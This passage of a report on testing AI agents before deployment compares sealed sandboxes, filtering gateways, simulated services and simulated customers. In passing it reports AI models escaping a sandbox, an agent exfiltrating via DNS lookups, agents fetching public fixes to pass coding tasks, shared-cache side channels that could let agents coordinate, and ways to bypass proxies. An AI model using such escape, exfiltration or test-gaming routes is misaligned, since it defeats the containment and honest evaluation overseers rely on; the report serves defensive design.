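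A new machine in a sealed sandbox has to contain everything the agent will need, because it cannot download anything later. That is easy for the support agent, whose tools are fixed, but hard for a coding agent. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,833 sessions in which agents wrote and ran code. In 30.8% of them, the agent used new software packages after its first turn, as it chose each step after seeing the result of the last.

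Loading every possible package in advance makes the machine large and slow to start. Sivaraman and colleagues instead keep several small snapshots, each with a common group of packages already in memory, and load anything missing from disk. A sandbox that first had to download its software, including three popular packages, took 17.4 seconds to become ready. Restoring a snapshot with one of those packages already loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. A sealed sandbox can use the same method if its local disk holds enough packages, but the agent has to do without any that aren't there.

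Each machine also needs limits on memory, processor time, the number of processes and the number of open files. Without them, one runaway agent can use up the host's resources, so that other agents' runs slow down or time out and testers may blame the new model. Wang and Zheng enforce such limits through a supervising program, which they consider adequate for buggy code. They say the kernel's own quotas are stronger against code that tries to exhaust the host on purpose. Only one of the five products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined capped the number of processes by default.

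### Keeping parallel runs apart

Testers usually run many sandboxes at once, and sandboxes without internet access can still be connected to each other. In Lu's example, an agent uploads a message to a package service that several sandboxes use, and another agent reads it there. According to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), isolation between sandboxes failed before isolation from the internet did in the July 2026 incident. A shared store that persists after a run can carry answers from one agent to the next, even without access to an outside network.

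Isolation matters for the results as well as for safety. If the tenth run of a test can read what the first nine left behind, ten successes are much weaker evidence than they appear. Each run therefore needs its own database branch, mailbox, cache and working folder.

Information can also leak between sandboxes that don't exchange any files. A host keeps recently read files in memory, so a second read is faster than the first. Code in one sandbox can time its own reads to infer whether another sandbox has recently used the same file. Abudraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*, detected this signal across containers, gVisor and virtual machines wherever the storage set-up let them share cached files. In a case study, they used it to distinguish several kinds of activity on a WordPress website. The signal largely disappeared when each sandbox had its own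 storage device or bypassed the host's file cache. A leak this faint hardly matters for refund tests, but it would matter more to a laboratory that wants to stop two capable agents from coordinating.

### The connection to the model

An air gap is possible only if the model runs inside the sandbox. Pilling was talking about a test by OpenAI, which has its own models and could run them on isolated machines. The retailer could do the same with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. If it instead rents a model over the internet, some part of the test has to contact the provider.

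If the harness runs outside the sandbox, it can make that contact, and the sandbox needs no connection of its own. The test as a whole is still not sealed, because everything the agent reads goes to the provider as text and the model's replies come back as tool calls. Some providers also offer tools, such as web search, that run on their own servers. The retailer has to turn these off, or the model can reach the internet even though the sandbox cannot.

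Coding agents often run entirely inside the sandbox, so the sandbox must let them reach the model. Prasakis's SideKernel has a switch that blocks all outside traffic except to the address of Anthropic's model service. A small program on the host adds the login details to each request, so the agent can use the service without holding them. *Tracekit Box* relies on a Firecracker feature that lets the host choose which channels a virtual machine gets. A channel that carries only model requests is far narrower than an internet connection, but the program at the other end could still have flaws.

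### What a sealed test cannot include

Some tasks fail without a network connection. A coding agent may need a package that isn't on the disk, and a research agent may need today's prices. As a compromise, *ReproBAIT* let agents reach a list of permitted addresses to install packages, but fully sealed the separate environment that held the hidden test data and did the scoring.

Other tasks end up testing something different. If the tracking query returns a connection error, the lamp test shows what the agent does when the courier's service is down, rather than how it deals with a lost parcel. A sensible agent might tell the customer that it will check again tomorrow, but a harness that requires a £40 refund would fail it and pass a reckless agent that refunds without checking.

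Sealing a sandbox can give an agent more reason to look for a way out if it leaves the agent unable to finish its work. Lu warns that when the intended route cannot solve a task, another service or the real internet may become useful to the agent. A sealed sandbox therefore needs strong host isolation too. A bare environment where nothing responds may also make it easier for a model to recognise a test.

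Supporters of sealing can reply that many tests need nothing from outside the sandbox. Suppose the new prompt tells the agent to end each conversation with a summary in a fixed format, which the retailer's help-desk software will read. The harness can feed in masked customer messages, collect the summaries and check that the software accepts them. This test doesn't need the courier's service, which has no effect on whether the agent puts a date in the right field.

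The reply is right about the format, but changing the format can also affect how well the agent does its job. Anthropic made its coding agent worse at coding by limiting the length of its messages, a change that had seemed stylistic. The retailer therefore has to decide task by task what it can test in a sealed sandbox. Address changes, complaints about damaged goods and questions about the returns policy need only the orders database and the policy documents, so the retailer can run both versions of the agent on them with every connection from the sandbox closed. Lost and late parcels need an answer from the courier.

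## The case for controlled access to outside services

The courier can give the most realistic answer about a missing lamp. Supporters of controlled access would let the tracking query out through a gateway and refuse almost everything else. They argue that much of what a change can break is in how the agent uses other companies' services. A new model might put a space in the tracking number, repeat a slow query until the courier blocks the retailer, or read "delivery exception" as a delivery. A simulated courier service has only the behaviour its builders knew about.

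AISI built its sandboxing toolkit partly because existing sandboxes were too restrictive. Some could run Python code securely but gave the agent no internet access. AISI wants to measure how well agents handle arbitrary systems and services, and it finds it hard to predict which tools a model will need.

Agents in production usually work under network rules too. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents on the same 89 tasks with and without security restrictions. They concluded that an agent's score without restrictions doesn't predict how well it will work under them. If the retailer puts the same gateway in front of the test agent and the live one, the test covers the network rules as well as the agent.

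### One tracking query, step by step

Suppose the tracking tool requests the status of parcel 4471. The sandbox's network leads only to the gateway, so the request goes there. Two working systems show what the gateway must do next. *Tracekit Box* describes one, a microVM system. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, documents the other, its evaluation platform Hawk, in *Sandbox Network Isolation*.

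1. The gateway looks up the courier's numeric address itself, because even a lookup can carry data out. A program can hide a customer's name in a made-up web address, and the lookup then travels to whoever owns that domain. *Tracekit Box* cites a case from September 2026 in which an OpenAI research agent reached an outside chatbot through lookups of this kind.
2. It checks the destination. Private networks, the cloud metadata service and the gateway's own machine are always off limits, whatever the allowlist contains. The gateway then connects to the exact address it checked, so that the domain's owner can't switch to a forbidden one in between.
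3. It reads the request. The traffic is encrypted, so the sandbox has to trust a certificate that the gateway issues. The gateway checks the method (GET normally reads, while POST, PUT and DELETE normally change something), the path and any other fields. Hawk first simplifies the path and drops certain headers, because some servers would take the real method or path from them.
4. It adds the credential. The sandbox holds only a placeholder, which the gateway replaces with the courier's real key, in one header and for one host. Cloudflare (2026) offers the same arrangement for its hosted sandboxes.
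5. It applies limits on the number of requests and, if the courier charges for queries, on spending. The lamp case needs one query, so a cap of twenty per run leaves plenty of room and still stops a loop.
6. It forwards the request over a second encrypted connection, after checking the courier's certificate. If the courier redirects the query to another address, the gateway starts again at step 1.
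7. It scans the reply. The *Tracekit Box* system removes the key if the courier has echoed it, including in several encoded forms.
8. It logs the request. Hawk records the method, host, path, status code and the rule that matched, but this log can lose entries. The *Tracekit Box* system is stricter and shuts down the machine if it cannot store a record that it must keep.

A live query also interferes with the masking of customer data. The courier recognises only real tracking numbers, so the masked copy has to keep them, and each one belongs to a real person's order. If the courier's reply names Maria Lopez as the recipient, a real name enters the sandbox and doesn't match the masked name, Anna Berg, in the orders database. The agent might then refuse a refund it should have given. The gateway should pass on only the fields the test needs, such as the parcel's status and dates.

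### A short example policy

In Hawk's format, a rule for the courier would look roughly like this:

```yaml
isolation:
  allow_requests:
    - host: api.courier.example
      methods: [GET]
      paths: ["/v1/parcels/*/status"]
      credential: COURIER_KEY
```

A GET request for `/v1/parcels/4471/status` matches the rule, so the gateway adds the key and forwards it. A PUT request to `/v1/parcels/4471/address`, which would send the parcel somewhere else, has the wrong method and the wrong path. The gateway refuses any request that no line allows, so it needs no line forbidding address changes, and it would also refuse an operation that the courier introduced next month.

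Some systems also allow explicit refusals. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, the documentation for its OpenShell sandbox, an engineer can open a whole API and then block one branch of it. This is convenient for a large API, but the engineer must know every branch that could do harm. The short allowlist is safer for a courier with one useful query.

The example restricts the path but not the query fields after it, so a status request with a customer's address in an extra field would still pass. The retailer could close most of this gap by adding its own check that accepts only tracking numbers from the test data and rejects any unexpected field.

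### Address, domain, request and meaning

Gateways differ in how much of each request they examine.

| Filter | What it checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The numeric address and port | Which of the services behind a shared address gets the request |
| Domain | The name of the host | What the request does there, and in whose account |
| Full request | The method, host and path, and sometimes the headers and body | Data hidden in permitted fields, and requests that are valid but make no sense |
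| Meaning | The text of the request, which a language model compares with a written policy | Anything cut off before the model reads it, and data spread over many harmless-looking requests |

Filtering by IP address is a crude way to control access to outside services because many websites share addresses. Wang and Zheng point out that a program allowed to contact OpenAI's API at one address may also be able to reach an attacker's service there.

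Domain filters solve that problem but don't check content, as Docker warns users of its sandboxes. This matters most on sites where anyone can open an account. *Aegis OS* (2026), a paper on a runtime for coding agents, gives the example of an agent that has a GitHub key for legitimate work. The agent could use the same key on the same host to publish private code as a public "gist", a shared text snippet, and only the path of the request would reveal the misuse.

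Inspecting full requests reveals their general content but breaks some programs. Under Hawk, Java clients and the remote-login program ssh ignore the proxy settings and can't reach any host by name. Browsers reject the gateway's certificate, and programs that need WebSockets or HTTP/2 also fail. A team that hits such a problem may turn inspection off for one service. OpenShell allows this for each policy entry, so the same file can set strict rules for one service and let another's traffic through uninspected. A reviewer therefore has to check every entry.

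The gateway needs a language model to judge what a request means. *CrabTrap*, from the financial company Brex, describes a gateway built for the company's working agents. The gateway first checks each request against fixed rules. If none match, it sends the request to a language model along with a policy in plain English. In one use, the model had to judge fewer than 3% of requests, so it added little delay. The model receives at most 4 KB of a request's headers and 16 KB of its body, with a warning if the gateway has cut the body short.

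Brex packs each request into a structured format so that the judge cannot mistake text inside the request for part of the instructions. The judge still reads that text, so a persuasive sentence in the body might sway its decision. A judge is most useful for agents whose requests nobody can list in advance. The support agent makes only one kind of query, which a fixed rule covers completely and at no cost.

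### Why a read isn't always harmless

Permitting every GET request is risky because these requests can do more than read. A GET request can carry data out in its path, query fields or headers, and the server can take any action in response. Clicking an unsubscribe link in a newsletter, for example, may change a record with a GET request. A courier could send customers a similar link to release a held parcel, and an agent that opened it during a test would release the real parcel.

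Conversely, a POST request may change nothing on the server. Copying a public code repository with `git clone` involves such a request, and Hawk makes an exception for it on three large code-hosting sites while still refusing uploads. Because the request method doesn't reliably show whether an operation changes anything, the retailer has to find out what each of the courier's operations does before it writes a rule.

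Read access can also spoil a test by letting the agent find the answer. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of agents, describes coding tasks based on bugs that developers had already fixed in public projects. The researchers removed the fixes from the sandbox, but in 24 of 66 sessions on one set of tasks, the agent fetched the project or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged 0.58, against 0.05 for the rest. The researchers couldn't always cut the network, because the set-up had to download code and install packages. Instead, they wrote rules for individual hosts, paths and methods, and tightened them after set-up, before the agent's first command. A coding agent can often work under this two-stage policy, but the support agent can't, because it needs the courier in the middle of its task.

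### Test endpoints, mirrors and saved pages

Some providers offer a test version of their service at a separate address. FedEx's *July 2023 Virtualization Announcement* (2023) lists the tracking API as one of the first two whose test version would return prepared replies. FedEx's *API Sandbox Virtualization Customer Education* explains that these replies are structured like live ones but don't always depend on what the customer sends. For example, a shipping quote stays the same whatever addresses the request contains. Amazon Business' *Package Tracking API static sandbox guide* describes a similar service that matches each request against patterns and returns a fixed reply.

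Test endpoints like these can show whether the retailer's software can log in and read the reply, but they are poor at exposing a model's mistakes. If the new model garbles the tracking number, the endpoint may still return a normal status. They suit the refund tool better, since no test can use the live version. The gateway is still useful here because the test service often differs from the live one only in its address and key. If the gateway allows only the test address, a wrong setting in the refund tool produces an error instead of a real refund.

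Coding agents mostly need packages, which testers can supply through a mirror, a server they control that holds copies of public packages. Some mirrors fetch missing packages from the internet on request, which saves work but passes the sandbox's request to the outside. *Tracekit Box* warns that the public proxy for Go packages works this way and can relay data from the agent's workspace. A mirror that engineers fill before the test doesn't forward requests, so data can't leave the sandbox this way.

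Filling the mirror in advance also keeps the software the same from run to run, which names alone don't ensure. AISI recommends identifying a container image by its digest, a fingerprint of its contents, because the image's tag can point to a different image after the publisher releases an update.

Saved web pages work similarly. A program outside the sandbox downloads the pages before the test, and the agent's requests go to the saved copies. Both versions of a research agent then read the same text. But the prices and news are out of date, and a new model that searches differently will request pages nobody saved. The resulting errors could make it look worse than the old model, whose search habits guided which pages were saved.

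### Enforcement outside the sandbox

These rules do little if the agent can edit them. In the *Avalon-M1* experiments, the agents had administrator rights inside the sandbox and could rewrite almost any file in it, including the tools that would have checked for tampering. The researchers therefore trusted nothing inside the sandbox and put the network rules outside it, in a proxy and a separate network policy.

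The network policy makes the gateway the only way out of the sandbox, and the gateway inspects the traffic that passes through it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the Kubernetes container platform, first blocks all traffic, then allows an agent only name lookups, its gateway and a short list of hosts, typically just the model provider. Without the network policy, the gateway works only if every program in the sandbox sends its traffic through it. Brex directs traffic to CrabTrap through settings in the agent's environment, which a program can ignore. Brex also suggests adding firewall rules, but it puts them in the agent's own container, where an agent that gained enough rights could remove them.

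A credential held only at the gateway adds protection if both layers fail. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on authorising agents' actions from a separate machine, ranks three ways to stop agents from bypassing a gateway. The weakest is to scan configuration files for tools that avoid it, and a locked network is stronger. The strongest is to keep every secret at the gateway, because a tool that bypasses it then reaches the courier without a key. The retailer should also ask the courier for a read-only key, so that the courier would reject an address change that the gateway let through by mistake.

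If the tracking tool runs in the harness, the retailer has to explicitly send the tool's requests through the gateway. Hawk's sandbox rules would not apply to them, because the program that runs Hawk's evaluations has open internet access.

Davidovich and colleagues probed their restrictions before every run. They tried forbidden connections, including attempts to get round the proxy through other ports and child processes, and checked that permitted actions still worked. If a probe failed, they discarded the sandbox and started another. METR says Hawk doesn't yet run such probes, and advises users to read the final settings before a sensitive run. On some of Hawk's sandbox types, a single asterisk in the list of allowed domains allows access to the whole internet and removes the proxy, along with its request log.

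The gateway is a target because it has to interpret whatever the agent sends and it holds the credentials. *Tracekit Box* used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs, to test the code that handles addresses, encrypted connections, secrets and returned files. The tests found nine faults, all now fixed. Few companies test their gateways so thoroughly. In July 2026, a flaw in the software behind a single permitted connection let OpenAI's models escape their sandbox.

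The retailer should therefore assume that someone will eventually take over the gateway, and limit what they would gain. It can run the gateway on a separate machine with no route to production, give it only the keys the test needs, and install security fixes promptly. The gateway's own traffic needs a firewall too. Hawk runs a separate proxy for each test run, with a network policy that names the hosts the proxy may contact.

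### What controlled access costs

Allowlists need constant upkeep. *Caging the Agents* notes that the addresses behind large services keep changing, so rules based on them go out of date, and that developers keep asking for temporary exceptions. Even a single service can need several entries. For example, downloading from Hugging Face under Hawk requires two hosts besides the obvious one.

NVIDIA recommends building an allowlist by watching the log of refused requests, adding what is missing and repeating. This works, but if a team approves every refused request, the agent's requests determine what is on the list. The University of Cambridge keeps its allowlists in the same repository as the code, so a colleague sees each new domain before it takes effect.

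The rules also make some tasks harder. Davidovich and colleagues' strictest policy combined an allowlist of 205 domains with a mostly read-only file system and no administrator rights. It made seven of the 89 tasks impossible, only one of them because of the network restrictions alone. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing only administrator rights lowered success to 66.9%, which is most of that drop. A sensible allowlist may therefore reduce success less than one would expect.

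Refused connections were nevertheless the most common obstacle. About a quarter of the runs with complete records hit at least one, and those runs averaged more than ten refusals each. The agents rarely gave up. The researchers ran two tasks 100 times with and without the policy, and the typical cost roughly tripled with it, almost always because the agent was building a workaround, such as compiling a tool it could not download.

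The restrictions also affect models differently. Under the strictest policy, Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points and its costs rose by 167%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell by 18.0 points and its costs rose by 16%. With only three runs per task, these figures don't give a reliable ranking, but they suggest that a comparison between an old and a new model can depend on the rules in force.

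A simple check can identify most of the affected tasks in advance. Davidovich and colleagues ran each task's reference solution under the policy before any agent tried the task. The agents' success rate barely changed on tasks where the solution still worked, but fell by almost 16 points on tasks that needed a different one. The retailer can do the same with a short script that makes each expected tracking query through the gateway. If the script fails, the fault is in the rules, not the new model.

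The last drawback is that the courier's replies change over time. Suppose the old version of the agent runs on Monday, when the courier lists the lamp as lost, and refunds the customer. The new version runs on Tuesday, after the parcel has turned up in a depot, and tells the customer to expect it the next day. Both responses are right, but a harness that expects a refund will fail the new version. Running the two versions side by side removes most of this difference, and replaying recorded replies would remove the rest. But neither method lets the retailer test a case before it happens, such as the courier marking a parcel as delivered to the wrong country.

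## The case for simulated outside services

A simulated courier service answers the agent in place of the real one. An engineer can write a reply showing that a lamp was delivered to the wrong country, and both versions of the agent then have to deal with the mistake.

Mistakes made on a stand-in also can't hurt anyone, since it holds no money and has no customers. *ClawsBench* (2026) tests office agents on imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other services, partly because an error on the live services could be irreversible. The stand-in can run inside the sandbox, so the retailer can close every outside connection and still test cases involving lost parcels.

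Some of the most useful tests involve faults that are rare in real life. Suppose the payment system makes a refund but its reply gets lost. A careful agent checks whether the money went out before trying again, while a careless one may pay twice. The reply might get lost once in ten thousand real refunds, but a simulated payment system can lose it in every run. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) compares 17 models on 500 support scenarios, and the instructions for its simulated tools let testers specify errors to inject.

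Finally, simulated services let the old and new versions start from identical conditions. With a real delivery service, a missing parcel could turn up in a depot between one run and the next.

### Four kinds of stand-in

Programmers call stand-ins "test doubles". Abseil's *Test Doubles*, a chapter on software testing, compares them to stunt doubles in films. Test doubles range from a single canned reply to a language model that writes replies as it goes, and they differ most when a service has to remember something. For example, if the agent refunds the £40 lamp and then asks the payment system for the order's remaining refundable balance, the right answer is £0.

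| Stand-in | Where its replies come from | Balance after the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed replies | An engineer writes one reply for each operation. | £40, because the reply never changes |
| Recorded replies | A recorder saved them from the real service. | £0 if the recorded run also paid the refund before asking; otherwise £40 or no reply |
| Stateful fake | A small program works them out from its own database. | £0, or £15 if the agent refunded only £25 |
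| Model-written replies | A language model writes them from a description of the service and the calls so far. | Probably £0, but nothing guarantees it |

Fixed replies are enough to check that a tool can read an answer, but they can mislead in the balance test. If the new version checks the balance after paying the refund and still sees £40, it may conclude that the refund failed and pay again. The old version passes because it never checks. The more careful version would then fail because of an error caused by the stand-in's fixed reply.

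Engineers can have an AI model write the fixed replies, but should check them. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) compares AI-written stubs, the code that returns these replies, with reference versions. In one of the two programming languages tested, about 63% of the behaviour in GPT-5.5's stubs matched the reference, and the stubs covered about 65% of what the reference contained.

Recorded replies keep the real service's formats and odd details without anyone having to understand them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes using past investigations as a test set. Testers give a new model the tool results from each investigation and compare its conclusions with the old model's. This works well as long as the new model would have asked for the same information.

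A stateful fake takes more work. Google's *Testing on the Toilet* (2018) defines a fake as a fast, lightweight implementation that behaves like the real service, and notes that the service's owners usually maintain it. A courier is unlikely to maintain a fake for one retailer, so the retailer's engineers would have to build their own. *ClawsBench* compared its fakes with replies from real accounts, and as a result fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug and documented 65 quirks of the real services.

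Fakes also leave things out on purpose. The imitation web applications in *CUA-Gym* (2026) have no sign-in, and they replace features such as payment processing with fixed stubs. Testing an agent in them would therefore not reveal that it handles expired logins badly.

Model-written replies are the most flexible, because a model can produce one for a call that nobody expected. But it is hard to know whether the reply is right.

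### When the new version makes a different call

Playback has no reply to a call that the old version never made. Suppose the old version looked up the order, checked the parcel's status with the courier and paid the refund. The new version first checks whether this customer has claimed for lost parcels before, and the recording has no reply to that check. The later replies may be wrong too, because they were recorded during a different sequence of events. The retailer is replacing the model and the prompt, which together determine what calls the agent makes, so it should expect this often.

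Some differences are harmless, such as when an agent reads a policy before a submission instead of after it (*Agentic Behavior Engineering*, 2026). If the stand-in returns its recordings in a fixed order, it will give each of these calls the other's reply. Matching each call by its arguments and the current simulated state fixes this, but it doesn't help with a call missing from the recording.

*Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make calls that are missing from a recording. The researchers recorded calls to 993 real tools, then ran a small model and 15 further-trained versions of it against the recordings. Of the 124,765 calls these agents made, 33.1% exactly matched a recorded one. Another 18.4% differed only in wording, so a language model chose the right recorded reply. For 13.8%, the language model wrote a new reply based on similar recordings, and the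 remaining 34.7% received an error. Nearly half of the calls therefore had no valid recorded reply. These tools were also easy to simulate, because the researchers had excluded any service that remembers earlier calls, as a refund system does.

A tester can respond to a missing reply by stopping the run. *NovaFabric* (2026) does this by default, even when the only difference is that the agent never used one of the recorded replies. Stopping the run prevents anyone from mistaking an invented reply for a real one. But if the retailer counts stopped runs as failures, it favours whichever version behaves most like the old one. If it drops them, it keeps only the runs in which the two versions behaved alike, so the change looks smaller than it is.

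The stand-in could also return the reply to the most similar recorded request. This is sensible when two searches differ only by a plural, but risky when the new model leaves a digit out of a tracking number. The real courier would reject the number, but the stand-in would return the status recorded for the correct one and hide the mistake. Approximate matching therefore tends to make an error-prone model look more reliable than it is.

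The results in *Firefly* show how hard it is to tell a wrong call from a valid one that differs from the known solution. In successful runs, 75.8% of calls exactly matched the known solution, while in failed runs 66.8% differed from the recorded calls in a major way. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that their simulator doesn't leak answers, but the same pattern would appear if some agents had found another valid solution and received errors for it.

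The last option is to pass the call to something that can answer it. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) looks for a recorded reply first, then calls the real service, and has a language model imitate the service if both fail. The retailer can't call the real service when testing refunds. This approach also makes the comparison unfair, because the old version gets mostly genuine replies while the new one gets more imitations. It is fairer to run both versions against the same simulated service from the first call, and to use the recordings to build and check that service.

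Playback is a stronger test when something other than the model has changed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays part of a recorded incident and runs the rest with new code. In one incident, an agent used an order number as the amount of a refund. The test sends that recorded request to the repaired refund tool and checks that a new spending cap blocks it. Across six incidents, these tests failed the faulty tools and passed the repaired ones. Tests that replayed everything, including the tool's own result, failed both because the repaired code never ran. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and checks together, so this mainly shows that the method works as designed. The method would suit a change to the retailer's refund tool, but it would provide little evidence about a new model.

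### How accurate model-written replies are

In 2023, Ruan and colleagues released ToolEmu, which popularized using a language model to simulate tools. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), GPT-4 simulated 311 tools in 144 test cases, and a test took about 15 minutes instead of about eight hours in a real sandbox. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it found to be real risks. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which uses ToolEmu, describes a mode that sets up situations in which an agent is likely to fail. This mode is useful for finding dangers, but it can't show how often they would occur in production.

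The reviewers judged whether the events were plausible but didn't check them against a real service. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared simulated replies with real ones in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*. They trained a small model on about 95,000 requests and replies from more than 7,000 APIs, some of them synthetic. For successful calls to APIs it had not seen in training, its replies scored 35.6 out of 100 for word overlap with the real ones, against 13.4 for GPT-4o. On APIs it had seen, it scored 74 to 86. On 158 tasks, agents succeeded about as often with this model simulating the tools as with the real tools, but noticeably less often when GPT-4o simulated them.

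Zhang (2026), in *MIRAGE*, compared several kinds of stand-in with real services on 110 scenarios from three small online systems.

| Stand-in | Right structure | Right structure and values |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded replies | 11% | 0% |
| Rules derived from recorded traffic | 13% | 1% |
| Nearest recorded reply, adapted to the request | 37% | 7% |
| Language model without the service's source code | 33% | 18% |
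| Language model with the source code | 99% | 93% |

The figures for the first two methods are lower than they would be in ordinary use. For two of the systems, the traffic records didn't include the text of the replies, so there was nothing to play back. The scenarios also concentrated on errors and unusual cases. But the third method had real replies from ordinary transactions and still reached only 7%. One service declines charges above $100, yet the first two methods both approved a test charge of $100.01 because the recorded traffic contained no refusal.

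The retailer can't see the courier's source code, so the 18% result applies. A stronger model may not help much. Zhang gave two stronger models 90 scenarios that the first model had failed without the source code, and together they got 11 right. Supplying one example reply for each operation worked better. It raised the share of replies with the right structure from 33% to 77%, and the share that also had the right values from 18% to 40%. The retailer should therefore collect sample replies from the courier before paying for a stronger model.

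Keeping track of changes is harder still. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the exact state of a simulated system, a tool call and the code the tool would run. Each model had to predict the reply and the new state. When the call changed nothing, the models got the state right at least 99% of the time. When it changed something, they got it right only 10 to 23% of the time. In a larger set of 1,300 samples, accuracy was 53 to 81% for a single change and at most 6% for five changes.

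A refund could change five things: the order's status, the balance, the refund record, the account ledger and a timestamp. The agent might not notice an error in any of them. When a call changed three or more things and a model got the new state wrong, four of the seven models still gave exactly the right reply in 50 to 64% of cases. The agent would read "refund accepted", and the balance could be wrong later. Models also invented rules. Three rejected valid wildlife records, claiming that a latitude such as 38.75 was impossible.

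Both studies gave models the source code, yet Zhang reports 93% accuracy and Liu and colleagues report far less, most likely because they scored the answers differently. Zhang checked only what the calling program could see and allowed for timestamps that differ from run to run. Liu and colleagues required every field of the hidden state to match, including values that no model could predict without running the code. Their lower figures therefore overstate how often an agent would receive a wrong answer, but they are still a good reason not to rely on a language model to keep track of a simulated service's state.

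*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes a compromise in which one model keeps a running record of the state and the simulated tools read from it. The tools invented information in 1.33% of cases, or 3.61% when a weaker model kept the record. They did so much more often when the researchers removed facts from the scenario description. For refunds, the retailer can go further and keep the balance in an ordinary database, using the model only for free text, such as a driver's note about a failed delivery.

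An unfaithful simulator can also make an agent look better than it is. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), agents succeeded more often when an untrained language model simulated the environment than when a more faithful simulator did. But fewer of the action sequences produced with the untrained model worked when the researchers replayed them in the real environment. The model could respond as if an impossible step had worked and keep its later responses consistent with that step, so the agent reached its goal in a situation that could not have occurred in the real environment.

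### Simulated customers

The customer is outside the sandbox too. If the new version asks whether a neighbour might have the parcel, the copied message contains no answer. Testers therefore often have a second language model play the customer, with instructions about what the customer wants and knows.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person worked through four of 18 retail tasks with the same agent. For the Americans, the agent's success rate differed from the simulated one by an average of 15.1 percentage points at each level of difficulty. On tasks where the agent had always failed with a simulated customer, it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with real people. Part of that gap may be chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs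 of each. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the rate with people was 39%.

The errors varied by dialect. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, for whom the agent also succeeded less often. The choice of simulator also affects the results. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate on the full set of 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

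A larger study found that simulated customers are too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators work through the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once, so the agent rarely had to ask for them. The people in the study were paid to play customers, and real customers may well be less patient.

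Telling a simulator to behave more like a person doesn't reliably make it do so. When Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, some habits improved, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds.

The simulated customer's feedback also should not alone decide which version is better. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated user gave one agent more favourable feedback than the others. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three sets of checks detected the favouritism.

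### Contract tests

A stand-in can become inaccurate within months, for example if the courier renames a field. *Contract Test* (2011), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, recommends testing against the stand-in day to day and periodically running separate tests that compare it with the real service. A program outside the sandbox could send the same dozen tracking queries to the courier and the stand-in each night, then compare the field names, data types and error codes they return. Parcel statuses may differ because real parcels move. These checks don't involve the agent or require opening the sandbox.

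The queries should include some that ought to fail, such as one with an impossible tracking number. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checks simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, an office application, against 50 real interactions, half of them failures. Before each comparison, the researchers matched the simulator's state to that of the real service, so that any difference came from the simulator's logic. Their code-based tools reproduced Lark's specific error codes and formats. A simpler simulator gave generic error messages, so an agent that recovered from errors in testing might still mishandle the real ones.

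Refunds must be tested differently, because a nightly test can't pay out real money. The retailer can compare the stand-in's replies with those from the payment provider's test address, but this only shows that two simulations agree. It can also compare them with logged replies from real refunds.

Contract tests can drift as well. The Code Whisperer's *who tests the contract tests* points out that a programmer can change a stub without noticing that it now contradicts the contract. *Fast tests for slow services* recommends a "verified fake", which reduces this risk because the same tests run against both the fake and the real service. If a test passes on only one of them, the retailer should correct the fake and repeat any comparison that relied on the faulty behaviour.

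### What the builders didn't know

The main objection to simulators is that they include only what their builders knew about the real service. Suppose the courier blocks any customer that sends more than 30 queries a minute. The old version of the agent never came close to that rate, so the limit isn't in the recordings, and nobody thought to add it to the fake or the contract tests. The new version checks each parcel several times. It passes every simulated test, but on its first busy morning it exceeds the limit and the courier blocks the retailer.

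Supporters of simulation can reply that a live test has gaps too, because it covers only what happens while it runs. If one parcel in 50,000 goes to the wrong country, 500 live queries will almost certainly miss it. Engineers can also add each surprise they see to the simulation and test every later version against it. And the retailer only needs to know which version is better, not its exact success rate. *C-World* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.883 between its simulated environment and real execution, where 1 means identical order.

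The reply is convincing for faults that somebody has already encountered. It is less convincing for ranking the retailer's two versions, which may differ by only a few points. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, changing only the simulated customer changed the success rate by almost nine points. The reply doesn't solve the problem of the query limit, because somebody has to learn about that limit from the courier's documentation, a few live queries or a complaint from the courier before anyone can simulate it.

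## The case for testing on live traffic

The courier's query limit won't be in any copy the retailer builds, because nobody at the retailer knows about it. People who want to finish a test on live traffic think many serious faults have causes like this, which the people building the copy don't know about. The engineer Charity Majors argues in *Testing in production* (2017) that many systems are too big to clone. A copy of Facebook would also need as many users as the original, behaving in the same way, and even a perfect replay of yesterday's traffic can't predict tomorrow's.

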